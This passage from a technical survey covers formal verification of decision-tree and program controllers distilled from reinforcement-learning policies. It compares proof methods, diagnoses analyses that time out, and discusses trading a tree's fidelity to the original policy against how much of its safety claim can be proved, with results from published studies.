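A product of two state variables in the action makes the loop nonlinear even if the physical system is linear. If the action contains $x \cdot v$ and both variables lie between 0 and 1, the usual linear bounds in a MILP allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at $x = v = 0.5$, where the true product is 0.25. Splitting the ranges tightens these bounds but adds 0/1 variables, as it does for a cosine. Boxes are also loose if the verifier treats the factors as independent. For example, the computed range of $x \cdot x$ with $x$ between −1 and 1 then includes −1, although a square is never negative.

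*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses programs in which each branch returns a weighted sum of the state variables, but the condition for entering it is a polynomial of degree 4. A box-based verifier cannot split the state space exactly along such a curved boundary. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because each condition is also the proof for its branch.

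### Programs with published proofs

Zhu and colleagues' method starts with one formula that imitates a neural network. It then searches for an inductive invariant for that formula, a region where some polynomial is zero or negative. If the search fails, the method shrinks the set of starting states and tries again. If it succeeds, the region becomes the condition of a branch, and the method repeats the process from a starting state that no region covers yet. Each branch keeps the system inside its own region unless an earlier branch takes over, and that branch has its own proof. The total proof work is therefore the sum of the work for each branch, and the verifier does not have to consider $p^T$ histories.

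| System | State variables | Branches | Time to find and prove the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s |

These times include the search for the program, so they cannot show how proof time depends on the number of branches. The cart-pole proof shows that the pole stays within 30° and the cart within 0.3 metres of the centre for all time, whereas the all-time proof for the three-leaf tree left out the cart. The two proofs use different models, though. Zhu and colleagues calculate each step with a simple approximation of the differential equations, and at least for the pendulum they replace sines and similar terms with polynomials.

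In separate timings for three systems, the degree of the polynomial strongly affected how long the proofs took. For the platoon of 8 cars, degree 2 took 173 seconds, degree 4 took 540 seconds, and degree 8 did not finish within 2 hours. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has up to $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients, which is 153, 4,845 and 735,471 for these three cases. For the pendulum, which has two variables, degree 8 has only 45 coefficients and took 24 seconds, about as long as degree 4. Degree 2 failed after 2 hours, presumably because no region with such a simple shape works. The number of state variables can therefore affect proof time far more than the length of the program does.

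*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma et al., 2020) uses programs that divide the state space with linear tests and apply a linear formula in each piece. During training, the program takes over when the network's action might be unsafe. The verifier propagates boxes through hand-made piecewise linear models of the systems for a bounded number of steps. It checks a range of coefficients at once, so training can adjust the formula within that range without a new proof.

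Anderson and colleagues built five such programs in each training run. Building all five took between 56 seconds, for a cruise control task, and 27,818 seconds (almost 8 hours), for a robot avoiding an obstacle. Two road-driving tasks came in one-dimensional and two-dimensional versions, and the second dimension roughly doubled the time (from 9,401 to 19,492 seconds and from 12,793 to 25,514). Anderson and colleagues attribute the shortest times to simpler safety properties. They do not report how many pieces the programs had.

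### Proofs about newer programs

More recent work often starts from code written by a language model. The steel-rolling programs in *From Language Models to Control Policies* all passed an audit that combined static analysis, Z3 proofs and tests on generated inputs. But neither the audited safety properties nor the search reward exposed a stall, in which a program stopped making progress. A controller that does nothing can be safe, so verification should also prove that the controller reaches its goal.

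*PLCWorld* (2026) tests programs written by language models for the computers that run factory equipment. It executes them against a simulated plant, which can find failures but cannot rule them out. The earlier studies it reviews formally verified how the programs run, but not how they affect the plant. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network instead of code, and a model checker computes the exact probability that the resulting policy meets its requirement.

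Proofs about a program should also cover the code that runs, including its rounding errors. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) adds a model of the physical system to the program as *ghost code*, extra statements that exist only for the proof. The executable code stays unchanged, and for one class of controllers the proof covers both exact and floating-point arithmetic.

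No published study appears to have measured how closed-loop proof time changes with the number of paths in a program controller for a single physical system. BehaVerify's measurements vary the size of the controller but include no physical system. Zhu and colleagues' programs have at most four branches, and each system has a different program. Marzari and colleagues assume in their recent survey that the policy is a neural network. For now, path counts give an upper limit on the work, and only a trial run on the particular system can show how far below that limit the proof will stay.

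## When an analysis times out: finding the cause and choosing a remedy

The table collects how far the studies described so far got with their closed-loop analyses.

| Work | Controller | State variables | Steps | Method | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, cart-pole | 2 leaves | 4 | 10 | SMT | none reported | proved in 1.5 s |
| *MoËT*, cart-pole | 8 trees | 4 | 10 | SMT | none reported | proved in up to 336 s |
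| Chang and colleagues, mountain-car | 3 leaves | 2 | 64 | SMT | 60,000 s | no verdict beyond 64 steps |
| Schilling and colleagues, quadrotor | 89 leaves | 6 | 30 | Taylor models | none reported | proved in at most 6.5 min |
| König and colleagues, cart-pole | up to 128 leaves | 4 | 200 | boxes | GPU memory | mean of at least 92.7 steps; 40 of 48 runs out of memory |
| König and colleagues, mountain-car | up to 128 leaves | 2 | 200 | zonotopes | none reported | 53 of 60 runs proved |
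| Jain and colleagues, as rerun by Schubert and Höller | 5 to 30 trees | bounded integers | unlimited | predicate abstraction | 12 h, 4 GB | verdict on 26 of 30 policies |
| Schubert and Höller | 5 to 30 trees | bounded integers | unlimited | decision diagrams | 12 h, 4 GB | verdict on 27 of 30 policies |
| Cascioli and colleagues | mostly 20 trees | integers or real numbers | unlimited | predicate abstraction, IC3 | 12 h | 6 of 21 proved safe, 9 timed out |
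| Serbinowska and colleagues, binary tree | 2,055 nodes | a counter and a Boolean | unlimited | nuXmv | 5 min | LTL verdict in 154 s |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 cars | 1 branch | 16 | unlimited | polynomial invariant | 2 h | proved at degree 4, timed out at degree 8 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the hardware ranges from a laptop to a data-centre GPU, the dynamics differ, and some start sets were tiny (the quadrotor's varied in only two of its six variables). Where no limit appears, the row gives a size that worked, and the method might scale further.

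### Look for a real failure first

No verifier can prove an unsafe loop safe, so the check that takes the least compute is to simulate the loop and look for failures. König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees, with caps between 2 and 128 leaves, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the 21, sampling up to 100 million starting states found an actual failing run. None of the remedies in the rest of this section would have made a proof possible for those 20 trees, because the trees themselves had to change.

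### What to log

Schilling and colleagues proved that the computed set equals the true reachable set if the verifier is exact in two steps, cutting sets at the tree's tests and propagating them through the dynamics. Any over-approximation therefore comes from these steps, so a log should record them separately: the number of sets before and after the cuts, their width in each variable, and the seconds spent on each step.

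| What the log shows | Likely cause | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| The number of sets grows by a steady factor per step | boundary crossings | fix the actions |
| The number stays flat, but the sets widen | over-approximation, or states that really spread | halve the start set |
| There are few sets, but each step is slow | the dynamics | simplify the dynamics |
| A solver reports nothing before it stops | too many leaf histories, or hard arithmetic | halve the horizon, then fix the actions |

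If the number of boxes grows by a steady factor, you can also predict when a run will exhaust memory. In the earlier cart-pole estimate, the number grew by 27% per step and the GPU could hold 4.4 billion boxes. A run that has reached a million boxes therefore has about 35 steps left, so waiting won't help if the proof needs 100 more.

You can fix the actions by simulating one run from the middle of the start set, recording its actions, and having the verifier apply that list instead of the tree. If the analysis now finishes in seconds, the cuts were taking most of the time. This fixed-action analysis proves nothing about the real loop. The widths it reports can also be misleading, because a fixed list doesn't react to the state, and on an unstable system such as the pole, the states drift apart without corrections.

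Halving the start set in every variable is a better test of the widths. Suppose the full start set leads to a set 0.08 wide at step 20, before any cut. There are three informative results for the halved set:

- About 0.04 means that the width is proportional to the start set. Either the dynamics stretch distances or the set's shape fits badly.
- Clearly less than 0.04, say 0.03, points to curvature, since the error of enclosing a curve shrinks with the square of the width.
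- Clearly more, say 0.06, means that part of the width doesn't depend on the start set. Rounding or a fixed error term in the model can cause this.

In the proportional case, a few hundred simulated runs are enough to identify the cause. If the runs spread about as widely as the computed set, the states really are moving apart, and a better shape for the set won't help. If they occupy a small fraction of the set, the wrapping effect is the likely cause.

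When individual steps are slow, one test is to replace the dynamics temporarily with a linear approximation. If the time per step drops sharply, enclosing the nonlinear equations was the slow part. Another test is to divide each step's time by the number of sets. If the time per set rises as the number of sets grows, the verifier is probably slowed by comparing every pair of sets to remove duplicates.

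A solver that works on one formula for the whole horizon produces no such log, so the user has to time it at several horizons, as in the sweep suggested for SMT formulas. The user can then separate the causes by adding the actions of a simulated run as constraints. If the formula is still slow when every action is known, the arithmetic is the problem, and removing leaves will not help much.

If an analysis stalls at its first cut, as the general hybrid-automaton tool did on all of Schilling and colleagues' problems, switching tools should come before changing the controller.

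### Merging leaves

Pruning redundant tests does not change the controller's behavior. König and colleagues merged leaves and dropped branches whose thresholds lie outside the state space.

How much this saves is unclear. The pruned and unpruned trees were safe for almost the same number of steps, but this comparison includes only trees whose first analysis ended with a violation before memory ran out. It shows that pruning leaves the verdict nearly unchanged, but gives little evidence about memory. Pruning should help less if the verifier already avoids splitting a set when all the leaves it reaches share an action.

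Merging leaves with different actions removes real crossings, but it changes the controller, so someone has to measure its performance again.

### Splitting the start set

Smaller start sets help, but cutting each of $n$ variables into $k$ parts gives $k^n$ pieces to verify. The times below assume 180 seconds per piece, the median for König and colleagues' cart-pole verifications on one GPU.

| Parts per variable | Pieces, 4 variables | Time | Pieces, 6 variables | Time |
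|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 48 min | 64 | 3.2 h |
| 4 | 256 | 13 h | 4,096 | 8.5 days |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8.5 days | 262,144 | 1.5 years |

The pieces are independent, so ten GPUs cut these times by a factor of ten. Memory is less of a problem, because the verifier can discard each piece's sets before it starts the next.

How much the cuts help depends on how fast the sets widen. If widths grow by 10% per step, halving them delays reaching a given width by about seven steps, and in six dimensions this takes 64 times as many runs. In the system that doubles distances, halving the widths gives a delay of one step.

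Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem for checks of a single neural network decision, where repeated splitting can require exponentially many verifier calls and the trade-off between scale and precision is especially severe in high dimensions.

It is therefore better to cut only the variables that matter. A variable with a single starting value needs no cuts, so splitting only the others into eight parts each would give the quadrotor 64 pieces instead of 262,144. Halving these variables one at a time shows which cut postpones the first crossing or false alarm the most. With six variables this takes 12 short runs.

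### Changing the shape of the sets

Zonotopes or Taylor models may remove the wrapping effect, while boxes are usually better if cuts dominate.

Richer shapes also take more memory. In four dimensions a box needs 8 numbers, while a zonotope with 24 generators, the most König and colleagues allow, needs 100, so a GPU can hold 12.5 times as many boxes. On the cart-pole estimate above, zonotopes would have to slow the growth in the number of sets from 27% to about 24% per step to reach the same step before memory runs out. They could still get further than boxes by avoiding a modest share of the false crossings, but König and colleagues don't report that comparison for cart-pole.

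### Merging sets

A verifier can also cap the number of sets. The algorithm in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), designed for neural network controllers, reduces the collection to a threshold size Γ before each control step. Computation then grows linearly with the horizon, regardless of the number of histories.

For a tree, a natural way to merge is to keep one box per leaf. After the cuts, the verifier replaces all pieces in the same leaf region with the smallest box that contains them. When every test compares one variable with a constant, that region is itself a box, so the merged box stays inside it and needs no further cut at that step. For the quadrotor's 89 leaves, at most 89 boxes enter each step, and the tree cuts them into at most 7,921 pieces. The total over 30 steps is at most 237,630 pieces, compared with a worst case of about $3 \times 10^{58}$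 without merging.

Merging makes the verifier treat any empty space between the merged pieces as reachable, though sometimes there is none. In the system that pushes its state towards zero, the sets [0.1, 0.3] and (−0.3, −0.2] lie in different leaves, so one box per leaf keeps them exact, while one box per step fills the gap between them. In other systems, the extra states may lead to new crossings or touch the unsafe set. Since a cap can replace a time-out with a false alarm, it makes sense to start with a high cap and lower it only if the analysis runs out of memory.

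If a solver times out on one long formula, it can solve it in short blocks instead, but errors then carry over from one block to the next (*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, 2023).

### Moving the thresholds

Crossings are frequent when the loop is often near a threshold. Simulation can identify the tests responsible by measuring, for each test, the share of decisions at which the tested variable lies within half a typical set width of the threshold. A test with a share near zero adds almost no work to the analysis, however deep in the tree it is.

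Better-placed switches can make the pushing system easier to verify, even if the tree is larger. Its controller switches at zero, which is where it steers the state. Suppose we add a third leaf that does nothing while $x$ is between −0.25 and 0.25. The start set [−0.2, 0.1] then lies inside one leaf and never moves, so the proof for all time takes one step. Sets that arrive from outside this band may be cut as they enter it, but not afterwards.

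This trick works only for a system that stays put when left alone. A pole falls over if the controller does nothing, so a cart-pole controller with only two pushes must keep switching near the upright position. If the motor can produce gentler pushes, a designer could allow them there so that a false crossing causes less error.

None of the studies in the table retrained a tree specifically to reduce crossings. König and colleagues come closest, with a training loop that uses the verifier's alarms. On cart-pole, the loop traces each violating set back ten steps and starts half of the new training runs from the resulting region. After at most 11 rounds, the mean number of proved steps had risen from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, possibly because the new training runs stopped at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps. Without the traced-back starting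 states, the loop reached at least 85.2 proved steps and scored 477, so much of the gain came from further training alone. On mountain-car, the proofs improved and the score rose from 84 to 92.

### Storing a strategy that is already safe

The remaining option avoids the closed-loop proof of the tree. Synthesis tools such as SCOTS and Uppaal Tiga lay a grid over the state space and compute which actions keep the system safe in each grid state. The resulting table is correct but very large. A tree that reproduces the table exactly has the same safety guarantee.

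*SOS* (2019) applied this to a car that must stay at least 5 metres behind another car it doesn't control. Uppaal Tiga first computed the safe actions, and Uppaal Stratego then used reinforcement learning to choose among them so that the car follows closely. The strategy was a list of almost 6 million entries, and the tree that replaced it had 2,713 nodes.

Ordinary tree learning would break the guarantee because a leaf normally takes the majority's action. Suppose a leaf holds ten grid states, and braking is safe in all of them but coasting in only eight. A majority vote would permit both actions. *SOS* permits only actions that are safe in every state of the leaf, and keeps splitting until each leaf has at least one such action.

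The same rule allows a tree to shrink safely. If one leaf permits only braking and its neighbour permits braking or coasting, a single leaf that brakes can replace both. This reduces performance. Making the tree 8.4% smaller increased the total distance to the front car by 10%, and shrinking it to less than half its size required doubling that distance.

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, compared several ways to build such trees, with a limit of 3 hours per run. These are some of their results for trees whose tests compare one variable with a constant:

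| System | Grid states | Leaves, keeping every safe action | Leaves, keeping one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Heating for 10 rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | (table has one action already) |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |

The trees in the last column are small because the algorithm can choose whichever safe action in each state lets it merge the most states. The heating controller's tree has 4 leaves and needs temperature sensors in only two of the ten rooms. The algorithm had no such choice with the aircraft table, and the resulting tree has more than one leaf for every five grid states. In the worst case, every state needs its own leaf. The guarantee still holds then, because the proof is about the table and doesn't depend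 on the tree's size.

A very small tree can be safe but useless. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) report in *dtControl 2.0* that the two-leaf cruise controller only slows down until it reaches its minimum speed. Using tests built from the equations of motion, they found an 11-node tree that keeps every safe action and performs optimally. They also warn that keeping only one action per state can break a guarantee of reaching a goal. If a state allows both waiting and moving on, the tree may wait forever. The synthesis tool can prevent this by allowing only actions that make progress.

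Most of the computation goes into the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The largest table above has about as many entries as a grid with 64 values for each of four variables, or 16 values for each of six. For an angle that ranges over 24°, 64 values are 0.375° apart and 16 values are 1.5° apart. The 1.5° spacing is wider than the 0.8° between upright and the cart-pole tree's threshold of −0.014 radians.

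The guarantee also has to cover the states between grid points. *SOS* does this by tracking lower and upper bounds on each continuous variable with an error-bounded numerical scheme, which also covers the time between decisions. Any change to the model requires recomputing the table.

The tree also reproduces the synthesised strategy, which may differ from the neural network that the designer wanted to copy. The designer can combine them by taking the network's action in every grid state where the table lists it as safe, and another safe action elsewhere. The result is still safe, but the tree may be much larger because the algorithm can no longer choose actions that merge well.

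A designer can also search for a small tree directly. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* couples Z3 with Storm, a model checker for systems with random outcomes. Z3 fixes some of a tree's choices, and Storm computes the best result that any completion could achieve. If even that falls short of the requirement, Z3 discards all those completions at once. The search can also prove that no tree of a given size meets the requirement, in which case further training at that size is pointless. The method works only on models with finitely many states, so a physical system again needs a grid first.

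## Choosing a size: fidelity to the original policy against what can be proved

Distillation usually leaves a designer with several trees of different sizes. To choose between them, the designer has to measure how faithfully each tree reproduces the original policy and how much of the safety claim a verifier can prove about it. The usual measures of fidelity can rank the same trees in opposite orders, so the choice of measure matters.

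### Three ways to measure fidelity

*Action agreement* is the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. For continuous actions, the equivalent is the average squared difference between the two actions. *Return* is the total reward of a run, averaged over many runs.

The third measure weights each wrong action by its cost. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the network collects from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ the total if it first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. The loss of a tree $\pi$ in state $s$ is

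$$\ell(s) = V(s) - Q(s, \pi(s)).$$

The loss at a state is zero if the tree copies the network there and large if the tree's action ruins the run. Bastani and colleagues proved that this loss, added up over the states that the tree visits, equals the return that the tree loses compared with the network. In training, VIPER samples each state in proportion to a related quantity, $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, which is the return lost by taking the worst action there.

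Their paper includes a corridor in which agreement and return rank controllers in opposite orders. In one version, the cells run from −9 to 9 and the agent starts at 0. The best policy walks left to cell −8 and steps down to a prize of 30 points. Cell 9 at the right end holds 29.5 points, and cell −9 at the left end holds nothing. Suppose the only candidate controllers are one that always walks left and one that always walks right.

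| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the best policy | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Return lost (total weighted loss) | 30 | 0.5 |

Choosing the controller that agrees most with the original policy can mean choosing one that scores zero. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) trains the tree to maximise cumulative reward instead of classification accuracy.

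The same thing happens in practice. In the bachelor's thesis *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) trained trees to copy a network that balances a pole with a continuous force. Two trees from the same training run had nearly identical structures and similarly low squared errors, but one scored a perfect 10,000 and the other 597. Cichocki's explanation is that the good tree never let the pole lean far, so the data collected while running it contained few states close to a fall. A tree trained on that data could get those states wrong with almost no increase in average error.

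Low agreement can also be harmless, or even useful when a closer copy of the network would be a worse controller. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for ten tasks into decision trees. On one version of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the tree scored 233 and its network 149. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network had overfitted.

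Return and weighted loss can also hide rare failures, because both are averages. One of the cart-pole trees that König and colleagues tested failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. Even if each of those runs lost all 500 points, the average score would fall by only 0.00006, which is too little to detect with any realistic number of test runs. Yet because of those failures, the tree can't be proved safe over a region that includes those starts.

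It therefore helps to record where the disagreements occur as well as how many there are. Farooq and Iqbal did this for their drone trees, which disagreed with the network in 2.1% of states. Only 7% of the disagreements were in states close to a collision, while 68% were in crowded areas with at least three neighbours in communication range. They say this is why the trees' safety figures were so close to the network's, while the figures for capturing targets differed more.

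### Drawing the curve

A designer can train trees of different sizes and plot each tree's fidelity against the number of steps proved. The system model, start set, horizon, verifier and verifier limits should be the same for every tree.

1. Train trees with leaf caps that double, using at least three random seeds per cap. König and colleagues used 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 leaves. After pruning, record the actual number of leaves, because a tree may stop well below its cap. Ringer and Tokic's mountain-car trees never grew past 340 leaves, even with a cap of 2,048.
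2. Measure return and agreement on runs that played no part in training or selection. The best of 21 trees on one set of runs is partly the luckiest. *MoËT* re-evaluates its selected models for this reason, and on three tasks most of them kept their place.
3. Simulate each tree from many starts and look for real failures. If a share $p$ of the starts fails, about $3/p$ runs give a 95% chance of hitting at least one. For 12 failures in 100 million, that is 25 million runs.
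4. Run the verifier under the same time and memory limit for every tree. Record whether it proved the whole horizon, raised an alarm at some step, or ran out of resources, and how many steps it had proved by then.
5. Plot one point per tree, and mark each time-out with an arrow to show that the true value may be higher.

At König and colleagues' median of 180 seconds per verification, 21 trees take about an hour on one GPU.

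A time-out gives only a lower bound on the number of proved steps. Suppose five trees with the same cap have 40, 60, at least 70, at least 90 and 200 proved steps. Their median is at least 70 and their mean is at least 92. Dropping the two time-outs gives a median of 60 and a mean of 100, so it lowers the median and can raise the mean.

König and colleagues use a sensible rule to compare two trees. A lower bound ranks above an exact value only if it is larger, and two lower bounds cannot be ordered. They compared two versions of their training loop on 48 matched pairs of runs. After three rounds, one version was ahead in 26 pairs and behind in 5. After the last round, it was ahead in 14 and behind in 2, and the other 32 were equal or undecided. More runs had reached the memory limit by the last round, so fewer pairs could be ordered, and the difference between the versions did not necessarily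 shrink.

Each cap needs several seeds because single curves are noisy. Ringer and Tokic shrank one tree for the continuous version of Lunar Lander. At each step, they removed the least-visited nodes, ran the tree again and kept the change only if the return stayed above a threshold.

| Leaves | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 713 | 82.8% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 52.4% |
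| 32 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 63.9% |

Some of the dips in this table are probably noise, because individual runs with these trees varied by about 90 to 160 points around averages between 137 and 237. The tree with 32 leaves had a much better average than the one with 126, and removing one more leaf lowered the average by 14 points, but it would be a mistake to choose 32 leaves without repeating the measurement.

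### A leaf-cap sweep on cart-pole

König and colleagues' sweep comes closest to the procedure above. The previous section described its 21 VIPER trees for cart-pole, three for each leaf cap. Sampling found real failures in all but one of the trees.

Only three of the 21 trees averaged at least 490 of 500 points over 30 runs, with depths of 3, 9 and 10. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, so a nearly perfect score did not require a large tree. Greater depth did not guarantee safety, since the trees of depth 3 and depth 10 both failed within 200 steps in some runs. The tree of depth 9 must be the one for which sampling found no failure, but whether it is safe remains unknown.

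These three trees are among the six that passed a 10-step check but not a 200-step one, so a curve drawn with a 10-step horizon would have put them at the top for both return and safety. The curve is still incomplete because König and colleagues published the number of proved steps for the three high-scoring VIPER trees but not for the other 18.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives a second kind of curve, in which the tree's behaviour changes while its size limit stays fixed. The table shows this curve round by round, with and without the training runs that start from the verifier's alarms.

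| Rounds of fine-tuning | Return, with alarms | Proved steps, with alarms | Return, ordinary starts | Proved steps, ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 496 | 63.8 | 496 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 459 | at least 79.0 | 487 | at least 70.7 |
| 2 | 445 | at least 85.1 | 473 | at least 74.5 |
| 5 | 429 | at least 90.4 | 468 | at least 79.8 |
| 10 | 423 | at least 92.7 | 477 | at least 85.1 |

Training from the alarms reached 85.1 proved steps after two rounds, while ordinary training took ten rounds to get there. At that point, training from the alarms gave a return of 445 and ordinary training gave 477. A designer who can run five times as many rounds may therefore get an equally long proof and keep more of the return with ordinary training. The comparison is rough because 26 of the 48 runs in each group had hit the memory limit by then, so the true averages could differ.

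### Does a faithful tree have to be large?

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured the smallest tree that reaches each score, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are smaller at every score, probably because VIPER weights training states by how much a wrong action there would matter. Raising the score from 20 to 21 takes six times as many nodes. Whether the extra point justifies the larger tree depends on whether the proof needs it, and the Pong tree never had a closed-loop proof.

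The size needed differs enormously between tasks. Swimmer, Hopper, Half-cheetah and Walker2d are simulated bodies that have to move forward.

| Task | Work | Leaves | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Inverted pendulum | Cichocki | 12 | matches the network | 10,000 |
| Swimmer | Cichocki | 12 | matches the network | 354 |
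| Mountain-car | Ringer and Tokic | at most 340 | −102 | −101 |
| Hopper | Cichocki | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3,766 |
| Half-cheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |

For the first four tasks, a faithful tree can be small, at least when fidelity is measured by return. For the last three, trees with about a thousand leaves still fall far short of their networks. Cichocki suspects the cause is the number of observed variables, which is 4 for the pendulum, 8 for Swimmer and 11 for Hopper. But Swimmer needs the same 12 leaves as the pendulum despite having twice as many variables. Cichocki also notes that a single bad action can end a Hopper run, because the run stops when the robot falls, whereas Swimmer can't fall. This difference fits the corridor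 example.

The two half-cheetah rows show why a percentage of the network's return can mislead. Bastani and colleagues' tree keeps 96% of its network's return and Ringer and Tokic's keeps 56%, but the second tree has the higher return, with about a fifth as many leaves, because its network was much better. The two studies may also have used different versions of the simulator. Bastani and colleagues did not report any proof about their half-cheetah tree, so their result shows that a tree can imitate a complicated policy but not whether a verifier could handle that tree.

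Besides adding leaves, designers can make a tree more faithful by giving it better features or slanted tests. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees agreed with the network in 78.2% of states when the trees tested raw observations. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9% at the same maximum depth of 15. In *MoËT*'s cart-pole plots, a mixture with slanted boundaries resembles the network much more closely than a plain tree does. The verifier then has to handle the added features and slanted boundaries. Some of the drone features depend on recent history, so the model needed extra state variables to store it, which enlarged each drone's state space by less than 12%.

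A leaf can also hold a formula instead of a constant. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a cart-pole controller is *stable*, meaning that it brings the pole back to upright instead of merely keeping it from falling. The tree they had extracted had a perfect score of 200 but was not stable. The network it came from was not stable either, so copying the network more closely would not have helped. They switched to another teacher, a classical controller computed from the equations of motion, and extracted a tree with 3 nodes and a linear formula in each of its two leaves.

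That tree also scored 200. A 3.9-second proof established that the loop returns to upright from any state within 0.03 of it in all four variables. The choice of teacher mattered more than the number of leaves, which had little effect because the proof uses a polynomial approximation of the dynamics and only the leaf that contains the upright state.

An exact copy of a network is the exception, because the network determines its size.

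### Is a smaller tree easier to verify?

For a single decision it is, because the verifier checks the leaves one by one. In a closed loop the evidence is mixed.

Farooq and Iqbal varied the depth of their drone trees and checked the results with a probabilistic model checker, which computes how likely each event is.

| Maximum depth | Leaves per drone | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported | 91.2% |
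| 12 | not reported | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,801 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,201 | 98.3% |

The depth-20 trees had 2.3 times as many leaves as the depth-15 trees and took 71% longer to verify, so verification time grew more slowly than the leaf count. Agreement with the original policy was 0.4 points higher for the deeper trees, but the verdicts were the same. No verification results are reported for the two shallower trees, which make up the half of the size range where a designer would look to reduce verification time.

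Farooq and Iqbal also distilled two other kinds of policy, in which the drones exchange continuous messages. Those trees agreed with their networks only 85% to 86% of the time and took about 3 hours to verify, compared with 52 minutes for the trees with 97.9% agreement. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the faster verification to higher fidelity. They do not report the sizes of the slower trees, so this is only a hint that higher fidelity does not always make verification slower.

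In the system $x' = x + 0.3u$ from earlier sections, an extra leaf can make a proof easier. Suppose the original policy is $u = -x/0.3$, which takes any state between −0.3 and 0.3 to zero in one step. A tree can approximate this policy by dividing the range into $L$ equal leaves, each using the policy's value of $u$ at its midpoint. The largest error in $u$ is $1/L$, so every added leaf makes the tree more faithful.

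After one step, all states lie within $0.3/L$ of zero. If $L$ is odd, the middle leaf covers exactly this interval and its push is zero, so (ignoring rounding) no test cuts the set again. If $L$ is even, there is a threshold at zero, and the verifier has to cut the set at the next step. Three leaves are therefore easier to verify than two or four. The extra cut adds little work in this system because the dynamics don't spread the pieces apart. In a system that amplifies small differences, such as cart-pole, a badly placed threshold can cause a new cut at almost every step.

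Running time can also be a misleading measure of difficulty, because the analysis of a bad controller may stop after a few steps when it reaches an unsafe state. A very small tree that drops the pole immediately will have the shortest verification time in the sweep. Times are comparable only between trees with the same verdict, which is another reason to plot the number of steps proved.

### Giving up a little optimality

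For systems with finitely many states, a tool can shrink the tree and check it in the same loop. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) extends the dtControl tools to systems with random outcomes. The user specifies a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree whose value from the initial state is within ε of the best possible. The value can be the probability of reaching a goal or of avoiding an error, or an expected reward.

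The tool first uses the model checker Storm to compute the best achievable value and a controller that achieves it. It then discards states in which the decision hardly matters. One test discards a state if the best and worst probabilities of success from it differ by at most ε. The tool learns a tree from the remaining states, and Storm checks the tree's value. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool discards states less readily and learns again. For trees with fewer than 50 nodes, it also tries to replace each pair of sibling leaves with one leaf. Storm checks every candidate, and the tool keeps the one that loses the least value.

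In one example, a robot crosses a hillside grid to a repair location while avoiding obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding south. The older tool, dtControl 2, needs 33 nodes to represent the optimal controller exactly. Leaving out the irrelevant states reduces this to 21 nodes with no loss of value. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough for a controller that goes up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down.

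Kinská and colleagues ran the tool on 38 benchmarks and took the best result from 12 configurations.

| Tolerance ε | Benchmarks with a tree of at most 15 nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 |

Most of the gain comes from the smallest tolerance. Some of it may be an artifact of numerical problems that kept the tool from handling certain benchmarks at ε = 0. At ε = 0.01, 18 benchmarks needed only one node.

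Such extreme results reflect the benchmarks as much as the tool. On one benchmark, a model of processes that compete for a shared resource, dtControl 2 produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. Every reachable state had the same optimal value whatever the controller did, so nearly all of the nodes recorded decisions with no effect. The one-node tree would agree very poorly with the large one on actions but perform just as well. If a distilled tree seems to need surprisingly many leaves, it is worth checking whether many of them encode choices that have no effect.

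Weighting states by how often simulation visits them doesn't preserve the guarantee. Kinská and colleagues reimplemented an older method that weights states this way and has no safe fallback, and it sometimes lost more than ε.

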